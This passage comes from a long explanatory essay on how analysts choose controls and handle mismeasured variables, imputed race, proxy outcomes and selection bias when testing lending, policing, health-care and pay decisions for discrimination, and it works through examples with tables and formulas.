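An analyst who studies disparate impact should not drop every control, either. If the lender that used postcode also used payment history, and payment history predicted default, the analyst should stop controlling for postcode but keep controlling for payment history. The law gives another reason to keep some controls. Ayres and colleagues explain that since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling on housing, plaintiffs have had to identify the policy that causes a disparity as well as show a statistical gap.

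Ayres and Jonathan Borowsky applied this reasoning to traffic stops by the Los Angeles police. *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, Hutchins's report of a talk by Ayres, gives the figures. The city's consultants had controlled for the officers' age, sex and records of complaints and commendations. Ayres removed these controls, arguing that such facts might affect what happens in a stop but could not justify a racial difference.

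| Compared with White people | With officer controls | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Black people: officer asks to search | 51% more likely | 76% more likely |
| Black people: arrest | 21% more likely | 29% more likely |
| Hispanic people: officer asks to search | 4% more likely | 16% more likely |
| Hispanic people: arrest | 29% more likely | 32% more likely |

(Hutchins seems to print the later figures in reverse order, so the table pairs them to match the fourfold increase reported for Hispanic people.) The 4% difference was not statistically significant but the 16% difference was, so the choice of controls determined whether the study found a significant difference.

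Whether Ayres was right to remove the officer controls depends on whose conduct is under study. Comparing stops by similar officers is reasonable for studying how an individual officer treats people of different races. But the department's conduct includes its decisions about where to send officers with many complaints, and controlling for complaints hides the effect of those decisions. Jung and colleagues also found that, in New York, controlling for every available variable made racial disparities in police searches look smaller.

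### Direct and systemic discrimination

Economists usually define discrimination as "differential treatment by group identity" (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2020, *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*). By that definition, the postcode lender does not discriminate. Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas have proposed a wider framework. In it, direct discrimination occurs when a decision maker treats people from different groups differently although they look the same in every other respect. Total discrimination is the gap in treatment between equally qualified people from different groups, and systemic discrimination is the part of that gap that is not direct.

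For the postcode lender, direct discrimination is zero and the whole 20 points is systemic. Suppose the lender also approved group B's applicants 5 points less often than group A's applicants from the same area. B's approval rate would fall from 56% to 51%, and total discrimination would be 25 points, 5 direct and 20 systemic. A regression that controlled for postcode would measure only the 5 points of direct discrimination.

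Systemic discrimination can also build up over several decisions. Suppose managers give women lower ratings than men for equally good work, and a promotion committee then applies the same cutoff to everyone. The committee treats men and women with the same rating alike, so a regression that controls for ratings will find no direct discrimination by the committee. But women still get fewer promotions than men who do equally good work. In a typical pay dispute, people who control for performance reviews are measuring direct discrimination at the last step, while those who object want to include the earlier steps too.

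The total is harder to estimate than the direct part because it requires a measure of qualification that earlier discrimination has not distorted. The managers' ratings can't serve as that measure. The firm might use sales or output instead, if it records them and managers do not give women worse territories or assignments.

### Capping a coefficient

Ayres has suggested a compromise for factors that are relevant but may carry too much weight. The analyst keeps the variable in the regression but limits its coefficient to the largest value that a legitimate purpose could justify. His example, as Hutchins reports it, is car loans made without full documentation, known as "no doc" loans. These may cost more to arrange, but no-doc status may also be strongly correlated with race. Ayres estimated that retail markups were twice as high for minority borrowers as for White borrowers. The extra charge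 that went with no-doc status was more than three times a reasonable estimate of the extra cost.

Suppose a dealer adds $900 to the price of a no-doc loan, experts estimate the additional cost at $300, and 40% of group B's loans are no-doc, compared with 10% of group A's. The dealer otherwise charges both groups the same. Group B then pays an average of $270 more per loan (0.30 × $900). This gap disappears if the analyst includes no-doc status as an ordinary control. To cap the adjustment at the additional cost instead, the analyst subtracts $300 from the price of every no-doc loan and compares what remains. Group B still pays an average of $180 more, which the additional cost cannot explain.

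Ayres would set the cap generously in the lender's favor, so that any remaining disparity is hard to dismiss. But Jung and colleagues object that specific limits on coefficients are difficult to determine and defend. In the car-loan example, the remaining disparity can be anything from $0 to $270, depending on the cap, and each side in a lawsuit can hire experts who prefer a different figure. Setting a cap is also unusually easy when the cost is in dollars. If a bad payment history raises the risk of default by 5 percentage points, it is not obvious how many points it should lower the approval rate.

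Capping coefficients is also harder when the controls are correlated. Suppose the regression also includes income, and borrowers with low incomes get most of the no-doc loans. If the analyst caps only the coefficient on no-doc status, the coefficient on income will grow and absorb some of the effect that the cap removed. The analyst may then have to cap that coefficient too, and justify the second cap separately. Jung and colleagues' method avoids many separate caps by letting each control count only as far as it predicts the outcome.

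### Heckman's objections

Robert Bornholz and James Heckman wrote their critique in response to a study of kidney transplants. The US allocation system gave priority to patients whose antigens, the markers the immune system uses to recognize foreign tissue, matched the donor's. This favored White patients, partly because Black people were overrepresented among patients with kidney failure and underrepresented among donors. Ayres argued that modern drugs had made partial matches less important, and that fairness to Black patients outweighed the small medical benefit. He would therefore leave partial matching out of a test for disparate impact but keep a control for the best matches, possibly with a cap.

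Bornholz and Heckman reply that a regression without the relevant controls tests only for disparity. Even if the decision maker treats people with the same traits alike, the coefficient on race will differ from zero whenever the groups differ in an omitted trait that affects the decision, whether that trait is a real qualification or "a smokescreen". They add that an outsider may be too quick to call a trait irrelevant. Ayres used a high school diploma as an example of a requirement with no medical basis for transplant patients, but Bornholz and Heckman suggest that education may help patients follow complicated instructions after surgery.

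They also object to the trade-off behind the cap. Ayres wanted to weigh equity against survival, but in their view he offered no principle for deciding how much of one to give up for the other. They read *Griggs* as allowing an employer to use the most productive practice available, even if a less productive one would reduce a disparity.

Their mathematics also implies that a kitchen-sink regression can mismeasure discrimination. Suppose each year of training raises a worker's pay by $1,000, and people with more training also tend to have more of other, unrecorded skills, worth another $500 for each year of training. Black workers average two years less training but the same level of unrecorded skills, and the employer does not discriminate in pay. The real pay gap is $2,000. But the regression gives a coefficient of $1,500 a year on training, because training also stands in for the unrecorded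 skills, so it predicts a gap of $3,000. The coefficient on being Black then comes out at +$1,000 to make up the difference, as though the employer favored Black workers.

If the analyst drops training, the coefficient becomes −$2,000. The right answer for disparate treatment is zero, and neither regression gives it. Bornholz and Heckman conclude that choosing different controls can't solve the problem. An analyst has to measure productivity or profit directly and see whether training raises it.

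Ayres has a partial answer to the charge that he tests only for disparity. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff first has to show only that a practice affects one group more, and the employer then has to justify the practice. The Wells Fargo analysis followed this order, starting with the raw gap and then running regressions that added the plausible justifications. Bornholz and Heckman acknowledge that one version of Ayres's test includes legitimate variables. Both sides therefore agree that somebody has to show whether using a fact serves a legitimate purpose, and that a regression of the decisions cannot show this. They disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, and about whether fairness can ever justify some loss of efficiency.

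Ayres has also promoted the outcome test, which uses no controls and which economists credit to Gary Becker. If a lender holds one group to a higher standard, the members of that group who get loans should repay more often than other borrowers. Bornholz and Heckman reply that this holds only for people at the margin, whom the lender barely accepted. Suppose a few members of one group are excellent and the rest poor, while everyone in the other group is mediocre. A fair selector takes the excellent people first, then fills the remaining places from the other group. The people selected from the first group do better on average, even though the selector applied the same standard to both groups.

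### Whether race can be separated from the facts being controlled for

The arguments so far assume that race can be separated from postcode, schooling or criminal record, which some scholars doubt is possible even in principle. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that a fixed attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment, because a person whose race had been different would have been a different person. Wasow and Sen (2025) quote his maxim "No causation without manipulation" in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*.

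A study of a drug's effect should not control for anything the drug changed, such as blood pressure after treatment, because this removes part of the effect. Statisticians call the resulting error post-treatment bias. If a test for discrimination treats race as a treatment that begins at birth, then a person's schooling, income and credit history all come after it, and almost any control could cause this bias.

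Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the perception of race rather than race itself. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change what a decision maker believes about it. Greiner's *Timing Is Everything* explains that the treatment then begins when the decision maker first perceives the trait. On this view, an analyst may control for an applicant's credit history, which existed before the loan officer saw the applicant. The analyst should leave out the officer's interview notes, because they were written afterwards and race may have influenced them. Gaebler and colleagues' study of prosecutors takes this approach, which is why it covers only the charging decision.

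Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements such as names, dialect, skin color and neighborhood, some of which researchers can vary or observe separately. Researchers can then ask precise questions, such as how a name affects an employer. But on this view, postcode may be an element of race and not merely correlated with it. If so, an analyst who controls for postcode is measuring only the effect of the other elements.

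Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the counterfactual approach to discrimination. The title refers to a television sketch in which the comedian wears white makeup to find out how New Yorkers treat a White man, much as the car-bargaining experiment compares the treatment of different races. Kohler-Hausmann argues that racial categories came out of slavery, segregation and other historical practices, so a study cannot isolate race by varying skin color or a name and holding the rest constant. She adds that calling an act discriminatory means judging it wrong, so the claim requires a moral theory of fair treatment as well as an estimate of cause and effect.

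In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) extend the objection to perceptions. They imagine a society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows members of this society a woman waving a stick and moving her lips, in some cases with warts and a pointed hat. The audience sees either a witch casting a spell or a lady talking to herself, though the anthropologist may think that the gestures are the same and only the woman's status differs.

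They argue that race can work in the same way. In one experiment they cite, people were more likely to interpret a push as violent if the person pushing was Black. Other studies have found that distinctively Black names lead people to make assumptions about social class and criminal record.

An analyst who controls for criminal record to isolate the effect of perceived race faces a dilemma. If seeing a defendant as Black includes suspecting a criminal past, that suspicion is part of the treatment, and by the usual rules the analyst should not remove it. An analyst who removes it anyway must do so because they believe defendants with the same record deserve to be treated alike, which may be a good reason but is a moral one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend what they think race involves and what fair treatment requires, but do not say that tests for discrimination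 are impossible.

*Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a federal case cited by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, provides one defense of the simpler view. The central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race "and everything else had been the same". Phenomenal World (2019) asks whether this is the right moral theory of discrimination. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) raises the same difficulty about machine-learning methods that define fairness by what would have happened if a person's race had been different.

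Another reply is to claim only that the experiments vary a signal of race, such as a name, and not race itself. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* argues from experiments of this kind. The résumé experiments are easy to interpret this way because only the name changed, so employers must have responded to it, whatever it made them think. Testers need a theory of race only to say which of those thoughts count as discrimination. The problem is harder with records of past decisions, because the analyst has to choose the controls before getting any estimate.

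Hu and Kohler-Hausmann and Bornholz and Heckman come from opposite political directions, but both pairs argue that researchers cannot choose the controls from the data alone. Bornholz and Heckman would choose them by asking what makes people productive. For a lender, this means asking who repays, which is enough in the postcode example because the two groups repay equally often. But suppose past discrimination has left group B with less savings, so that its members default more often after losing a job. Controlling for the risk of default would then count the resulting gap as justified. Many people would accept this, because the lender did not cause the difference in savings and would lose money by ignoring it. Others would say that it makes group B suffer twice from the same injustice.

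## Incomplete variables, recorded with error or by a stand-in

An analyst may control for the right variable but have poor data on it. The first hypothetical lender approves 90% of applicants with good payment histories and 30% of those with bad ones, regardless of group. Suppose the lender sees the true histories, but the analyst's copy of the file has the wrong history for one in five applicants, chosen at random.

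### Controlling for a flawed record

| Recorded history | A: applicants | A: truly good | A: approved | B: applicants | B: truly good | B: approved | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 680 | 640 (94%) | 588 (86.5%) | 500 | 400 (80%) | 390 (78%) | −8.5 points |
| Bad | 320 | 160 (50%) | 192 (60%) | 500 | 100 (20%) | 210 (42%) | −18 points |

The lender treats the two groups alike, yet the analyst finds a gap at both levels of recorded history. The gap averages about 12.4 points over all 2,000 applicants, so controlling for the flawed record removes only about a third of the raw 18-point gap.

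The rest is omitted-variable bias. Among applicants whose record is good, 94% of group A but only 80% of group B really have good histories, because group B has more bad histories that can be misrecorded as good. Multiplying that 14-point difference by the 60-point effect of a good history gives the gap of 8.5 points. Even if the record were right 95% of the time, the average gap would still be about 4 points.

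The error can also hide discrimination. The second hypothetical lender imposed an 18-point penalty on group B that did not show in the raw figures. With a record that is right 80% of the time, the analyst would find an average penalty of only 5.6 points. In general, random error in a control leaves the estimate somewhere between the raw gap and the fully adjusted one. In the Boston mortgage study, which drew complaints about data quality, Black and Hispanic applicants had weaker credit histories, so random errors in recording those histories would probably have made discrimination look worse than it was. Coarse categories cause a similar bias. If a file records only "good" or "bad" when the lender saw the number of missed payments, the groups can still differ in missed payments within each category.

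None of this applies if the lender used the same flawed file as the analyst. In that case the lender acted on the recorded history, so a test for disparate treatment should control for it, errors included.

An analyst who knows the error rate can undo the damage. In group A, the lender approved 780 applicants, of whom 588 have a good record. If G is the number of approved applicants with truly good histories, then

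588 = 0.8 × G + 0.2 × (780 − G)

so G is 720. The same reasoning applied to all of group A's applicants gives 800 with good histories, and 720 out of 800 is the true approval rate of 90%. For group B the calculation gives 450 out of 500, also 90%, and the gap disappears.

The correction needs an error rate, which usually comes from checking a sample of files against a better source. It also assumes that errors are equally common in both groups and among approved and refused applicants. An analyst who believed the record was right 90% of the time would still find a 5.4-point gap among applicants with good histories.

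### The reverse-regression debate

In the early 1980s, several statisticians argued that error of this kind made the usual regressions exaggerate discrimination in pay. These direct regressions test whether men earn more than equally qualified women. The statisticians proposed a reverse regression, which tests whether men are less qualified than women who earn the same, as one would expect if employers favored men.

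The two questions can have opposite answers. Goldberger (1984), in *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination*, gives an example from the 1960 census. Among men who had finished high school but not gone to college, the median income was $5,529 for White men and $3,735 for non-White men. Among men who earned $5,000 to $6,000, White men had a median of 11.4 years of schooling and non-White men 10.4. By the first comparison, employers favored White men, but by the second, White men needed more schooling to earn the same money.

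Delores Conway and Harry Roberts brought reverse regression to wide attention in 1983 with a study of 274 employees of a Chicago bank. Their direct regression, which controlled for education, experience and age, showed that the bank paid men about 16% more than women with the same qualifications. Their reverse regression found almost no difference in qualifications between men and women on the same salary, which implies that the bank overpaid men by only about 3%. Goldberger remarks that it was obvious why the method would appeal to employers facing lawsuits.

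His analysis starts with the case in which the reformers had a point. Suppose that salary depends on a true qualification, on sex and on chance, and that the analyst sees the qualification only with random error. Let γ be the premium for being a man, β the value of one unit of the qualification, and μ the amount by which men exceed women in it on average. Then

direct estimate = γ + (1 − r) × βμ

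reverse estimate = γ − [(1 − s) / s] × βμ

Here r is the share of the variation in the recorded qualification, within each sex, that is real rather than error, and s is the share of the variation in salary, within each sex, that reflects the qualification. Suppose men average two more years of relevant experience than women, each year is worth $1,000 in salary, and the employer does not discriminate. Then βμ is $2,000 and γ is zero. If r and s are both 0.8, the direct regression shows a premium of $400 for men, and the reverse regression shows a penalty of $500 for men.

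The reverse estimate is right only if s equals 1, meaning salary follows productivity exactly. Some supporters of the method thought this plausible because an employer has no reason to add a random amount to anyone's pay. Goldberger answers that they had confused an incomplete record with an erroneous one. An employer may learn things in an interview that aren't in the file. If what it learns is equally favorable, on average, for men and women with the same recorded qualifications, the direct regression is correct even though the file is incomplete. The reverse estimate is then too low, and can indicate discrimination against men when the employer favors them.

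This happens with the first lender, even with a perfect record of payment histories. Among approved applicants, 92% of group A and 75% of group B had good histories. Among refused applicants, the figures were 36% and 12.5%. A reverse comparison would therefore suggest that the lender demands more of group A, although it applies one rule to everyone. Comparing applicants who got the same decision does not remove the difference in the groups' histories, because history does not fully determine the decision.

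Goldberger found only one model that justifies reverse regression when the data include several qualifications. In that model, every recorded qualification is an effect of a single underlying productivity, and pay follows that productivity exactly. This is an odd way to treat schooling or experience, which are presumably causes of productivity. The model can be tested, because it implies that each qualification, used alone in a reverse regression, should give the same estimate apart from sampling error.

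For the Chicago bank, the six estimates ranged from −1.07 to 1.54 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a direct estimate of 0.15. The formal test still did not reject the model, but this is weak support because only 37 of the employees were women and the estimates were very imprecise. The test decisively rejected the model for both sex and race in a national survey of 4,542 people, which other economists had used to argue against widespread discrimination. Green and Ferber (1984), in *Employment Discrimination*, applied the test to faculty salaries at a large university, obtained 11 inconsistent estimates, and concluded that reverse regression was biased there too.

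A more modest proposal is to run both the direct and reverse regressions and treat the two estimates as bounds on the true premium. Hull (2015) shows in his teaching notes, *14.662 Recitation 10*, that this works when one qualification is mismeasured, because the direct estimate is then too high and the reverse estimate too low. It can fail when more than one is mismeasured. In a numerical example of Goldberger's, the true premium is 1, but the direct estimate is 2.33 and the reverse estimate is 1.27.

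Conway and Roberts also argued that fairness requires looking at both comparisons, whatever process produced the data. No statistical argument can refute this. But if the groups differ in their qualifications, a decision maker who applies the same rule to everyone will usually fail the reverse standard, as the lender does, and could pass it only by treating similar people differently.

### Errors that differ between groups

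The calculations so far assume that the records are equally accurate for both groups. Suppose instead that group B's records are accurate, but half of group A's bad histories are missing because its members often borrow from lenders who do not report to credit bureaus. In the records, 900 applicants from group A then have good histories, though 100 of them actually have bad ones. The lender approves 83% of these 900 and 90% of the group B applicants with good histories, so an analyst would conclude that the lender favors group B.

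Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, study this problem in models that governments use to predict risk. Public agencies in the United States often have medical claims for people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, but not for people with private insurance. If a privately insured parent has had mental health treatment, the file may show zero treatments. This zero isn't flagged as missing, as an ordinary missing value would be, so the entry looks the same as that of a parent who had no treatment.

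During training, these false zeros weaken the apparent link between treatment and the outcome, so the model gives less weight to treatment and more to correlated facts that are fully recorded. When the model is used, they usually lower the predicted risk of people whose treatment is missing from the data. Since an agency typically investigates or helps a fixed number of families, selecting fewer from one group means selecting more from the other. Akpinar and colleagues show that the effect can run the other way in theory, if the features are related in certain ways, but they seldom found this in real data.

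Their most realistic test used records of births from a US county. They trained a model to predict whether child protective services would remove a newborn from the family within three years. They then set the parents' behavioral health records to zero for everyone not on Medicaid and retrained the model. The new model flagged families on Medicaid about 10% more often. The true effect of missing records could be larger, because the original data probably already lacked many of the private records.

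Removing the behavioral health records altogether might look like a fair solution. It reversed the disparity between families on Medicaid and the others, but it also increased the number of Black families flagged when the county selected fewer than about 7% of all families. Other standard remedies also did badly, in experiments on records of criminal defendants where the researchers deleted some people's prior convictions on purpose:

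- Filling in every zero with a plausible value gave convictions to many people who really had none, and the model then flagged too many people from the group with missing records.
- Training only on people with at least one recorded conviction gave the right weights. But the model still had to make predictions from files with missing convictions, and the disparity grew.

The researchers propose a two-part correction. If the file captures a share m of the true values, the model's average error on the recorded data is a mixture of its error on the true data, with weight m, and its error when the feature is zero, with weight 1 − m. The training procedure can therefore recover the error on the true data as

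(1 / m) × error on recorded data − [(1 − m) / m] × error with the feature set to zero

When the model is used, each zero is replaced by the average true value among people whose record shows zero. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people had five treatments each, the rest had none, and the file records the treatments of only half of those treated. The file then shows 800 zeros, of which 200 should be fives, so the replacement value is 200 × 5 / 800 = 1.25.

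In the experiments, this correction greatly reduced the disparity with little or no loss of accuracy. But it needs a value of m for each group, which Akpinar and colleagues estimate from the same incomplete data by assuming that records go missing at random within each group. That was true in their experiments because they had deleted the records themselves. It might not be true of parents who pay privately to keep a treatment out of public files.

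### Guessing the protected attribute

Sometimes the incomplete variable is the protected attribute itself. US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race except for mortgages, so regulators who want to test car loans or credit cards have to guess it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines census data on surnames with census data on neighborhoods:

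P(race | surname, place) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 60% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White. The applicant's neighborhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 3 in 10,000 of its White residents. The relative weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for White, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or one third. The method assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to neighborhood. It also assumes that applicants resemble the residents counted in the census, though people who apply for a given loan may be richer or poorer than their neighbors.

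These probabilities can distort a measured disparity in either direction. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from the east of a city, where 20% of applicants belong to group B, and 1,000 from the west, where 80% do. It approves 720 from the east and 480 from the west. The analyst knows these figures but not any individual's group, and two very different lenders could have produced them.

| What the lender considers | A's approval rate | B's approval rate | True gap |
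|---|---|---|---|
| Only where people live | 67.2% | 52.8% | 14.4 points |
| Only which group they belong to | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

Analysts commonly assign each person to the most likely group. This puts everyone from the east in group A and everyone from the west in group B, and gives a gap of 24 points, which is too large for the first lender and too small for the second. Other analysts count each person partly in each group, so that someone from the east counts as 0.8 of a person in A and 0.2 in B. This gives a gap of 14.4 points, which is right for the first lender and far too small for the second.

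Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues showed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019) that the weighted estimate is correct if, among people with the same guessed probability, the decision is unrelated to their actual race. A lender that discriminates directly breaks this condition, so the weighted method fails in the case that a test for disparate treatment is meant to detect. Assigning people to groups adds further errors, which may or may not offset one another.

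Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou later proved that guesses based on a separate dataset, such as the census, generally cannot determine the disparity, and showed how to calculate the full range of disparities consistent with the data. In the example, the lender may have approved anywhere from none to all 200 of group B's applicants in the east. In the west it approved 480 people, at most 200 of them from group A, so between 280 and 480 were from group B. The true gap could be anything from 64 points against group B to 16 points in its favor. Better guesses narrow the range quickly. If 95% of the applicants on each side of the city belonged to one group, the gap would be between 14 and 34 points against group B for the same approvals.

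Extra assumptions can narrow the range too. Suppose the analyst assumes that group B's applicants do no better than their neighbors from group A, and that applicants from the west do no better than members of the same group from the east. The gap must then lie between 14.4 and 40 points, the figures for the two lenders in the table. The US tax agency does not record race, so Hadi Elzayn and colleagues used this reasoning to study its audits. They estimated that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Even the lower figure is a large disparity, so the main finding holds despite the uncertainty about race.

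Recorded race can also be unreliable if different people recorded it. Doctors may apply risk estimates from studies that classify patients' race in one way to patients classified in another. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2025), in *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification*, find that the resulting bounds on a patient's risk can be wide, and that the information needed to narrow them is available only in special cases.

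### When the recorded outcome is wrong

A test for disparate impact requires a record of an outcome such as repayment, reoffending or illness. Often the recorded outcome is only a proxy for the one of interest, as arrest is for crime. If the proxy's errors are systematic, the result is called label bias, because "label" is the machine-learning term for the outcome a model learns to predict. Lenders also don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, which is a separate problem.

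US health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose patients for programs that give extra care to those with complex needs. In the best-known case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sicker patients tend to cost more, but because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients.

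The study compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Black patients at very high risk had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

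Cost was the wrong measure of need, so patients of different races with the same expected cost were not equally sick. An ordinary check of the algorithm's accuracy would have missed this problem, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both races. An analyst who controlled for cost when testing who got into the program would also have missed it.

Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried changing the outcome the algorithm predicted to a combination of cost and health. This change cut the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth, or by 84% according to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication.

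The study could detect the bias because it had a second measure of need, the number of chronic conditions. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) explains that the second measure must depend on true need and must not be related to race in any other way. Under those conditions, if patients with the same score differ by race on the second measure, they must also differ by race in true need. Finding no difference on the second measure doesn't prove that true need is equal, because the measure may be too noisy to show a difference.

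Counts of chronic conditions may not fully meet this requirement, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record. If Black patients had less access to doctors, their records probably missed more of their illnesses. In that case, the true disparity was larger than the study found.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a feature can make a predictive model worse when the model learns from a proxy for the true outcome. People who build models usually include all the available data because they assume a useless feature does no harm. For example, judges in many US courts use scores that estimate a defendant's risk of committing another crime, but the builders of these scores have data only on arrests and convictions.

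Consider two people who have each been arrested twice. One lives in a heavily policed area, where half of all offenses lead to arrest, and the other lives in an area where a fifth do. The first has probably committed about four offenses and the second about ten. Suppose the average is six offenses, and people's counts tend to move halfway back toward the average over the next period.

| | Past arrests | Past offenses | Future offenses | Future arrests |
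|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed area | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Lightly policed area | 2 | 10 | 8 | 1.6 |

A model that uses the neighborhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person. A judge who reads this as a higher risk of crime will rank the two people in the wrong order. Without the neighborhood, the model would give them the same score, which is also wrong but less so.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition. With the other features held constant, if a feature is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse, then leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome. For a linear model, their formula for the change in average squared error from adding a feature comes to

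c × (c − 2k) × V

where c is the feature's coefficient in predicting the proxy, k is the coefficient it would have in predicting the true outcome, and V is the variation in the feature that the other features do not explain. If c and k have opposite signs, the result is positive and the feature does harm. If they are equal, the result is negative and the feature helps. The formula also implies that a feature does harm when the signs agree but c is more than twice as large as k. A feature can therefore be a real sign of risk and still make the predictions worse, if the proxy exaggerates its importance enough.

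If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features, adding features is still worthwhile. Arrests do not meet this condition, because the chance of arrest for the same offense depends on where the police are.

To see how the condition works in practice, the researchers used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. One model predicted future arrests from age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who actually committed further crimes, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The simpler model was better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and the fuller model was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data cannot show which is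 true, so anyone who includes or excludes the district is making an assumption about reoffending.

For health care, they had a direct measure of the outcome. They trained two models to predict future costs, using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released to mimic the original records. The larger model used 150 features, including demographics and past spending, and the smaller one used only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected for a care program had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every program size, the smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients. Past spending had helped the larger model predict costs, but it mostly reflected access to care.

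### Correcting for a mismeasured outcome

The most direct remedy is to collect the true outcome. If collecting it for everyone is too expensive, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest doing so for a smaller group, which may be enough to compare models even if it is too small to train one. This group has to resemble the people on whom the model will be used. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a 2025 study, tested a method of choosing among candidate outcomes with a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, so it still required a recorded outcome that was better than cost.

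If the true outcome cannot be observed, an analyst can model how the errors arise. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) uses diabetes as an example. Earlier research estimated that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes do not know they have it, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Suppose 10% of people in both groups have the disease. Then 7.1% of the uninsured and 8.4% of the insured will have a recorded diagnosis, and a model trained on these records will wrongly predict that the uninsured are less likely to have diabetes.

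Dividing each rate by the share of cases that doctors diagnose, 0.71 or 0.84, brings both back to 10%. Mikhaeil and colleagues use a more flexible version, in which uninsured people need more severe symptoms before they get a diagnosis. They tested it on a national health survey that also measured blood sugar, which showed who had diabetes. Their model's predictions were close to the true rates for both groups. Models trained on diagnoses alone underestimated the risk, and including insurance status made the underestimate worse for the uninsured.

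The correction worked because someone had already measured how many cases go undiagnosed, which the diagnosis records alone could not have shown. Crime has no equivalent of a blood test. Mikhaeil and colleagues also applied their method to a simulation of policing and arrests. It nearly matched a model trained on the true outcomes, but only when they gave it roughly the right relationship between neighborhood and crime. With the wrong relationship, its errors again varied with the level of policing. They recommend trying a range of values in such cases and reporting how much the predictions change.

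If the errors in the outcome depend on race, correcting them may also require using race, so that two people with otherwise identical files get different scores. Mikhaeil and colleagues acknowledge that this may legally count as disparate treatment, and do not think the conflict between correcting the errors and avoiding disparate treatment has a general solution.

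## People and outcomes missing from the records

Records can be accurate about everyone in them and still mislead, because the decision maker helps determine what goes into them. Police records describe the people officers stopped, but not those they saw and ignored. Courts and banks keep a file on every defendant and loan applicant, but a court learns how a defendant behaves after release only if a judge grants it, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan.

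### How stop records can reverse the truth

Suppose police officers in a town come across 100 White and 100 Black civilians in circumstances that might lead to a stop. Half the encounters in each group are serious, such as a suspected assault, and half are minor, such as jaywalking. Officers stop White civilians only in serious cases, but stop Black civilians in every case. They use force on 40% of White civilians in serious cases, 50% of Black civilians in serious cases, and 16% of Black civilians in minor cases.

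| Type of case | White: encounters | White: stops | White: force | Black: encounters | Black: stops | Black: force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Minor | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 33 |

Officers in the town stopped Black civilians more readily than White civilians and used force on them more often in serious cases. In 100 encounters with each group, they used force on 33 Black civilians and 20 White civilians. But the town records only stops, and officers used force on 33% of the Black civilians they stopped and 40% of the White civilians. Officers therefore seem to treat White civilians more harshly, because the minor stops of Black civilians seldom led to force and so lowered the rate for Black civilians.

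Restricting the data to stops amounts to controlling for whether officers stopped someone. Because race affected whom officers stopped, this causes post-treatment bias. Recording how serious each case was would only partly help. An analyst could then compare the serious stops and find the true 10-point gap, but the minor stops would include no White civilians to compare with the Black civilians. The analyst would also miss eight uses of force that happened only because officers made those minor stops.

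### A correction for discriminatory stops

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that this problem undermines much of the research on race and police force, and that better control variables often can't fix it. They study encounters rather than individuals, and ask what officers would have done if someone of another race had been in the same place, behaving in the same way. They count the effect of race from the moment an officer sees a civilian. If an officer stops someone because of race and then uses force, the force counts as discriminatory even if the officer would also have used force on a White civilian after a stop.

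Let ρ be the share of recorded stops of Black civilians that officers would not have made if the civilian had been White. Then

effect per stop of a Black civilian = recorded gap in force + ρ × rate of force in stops of White civilians

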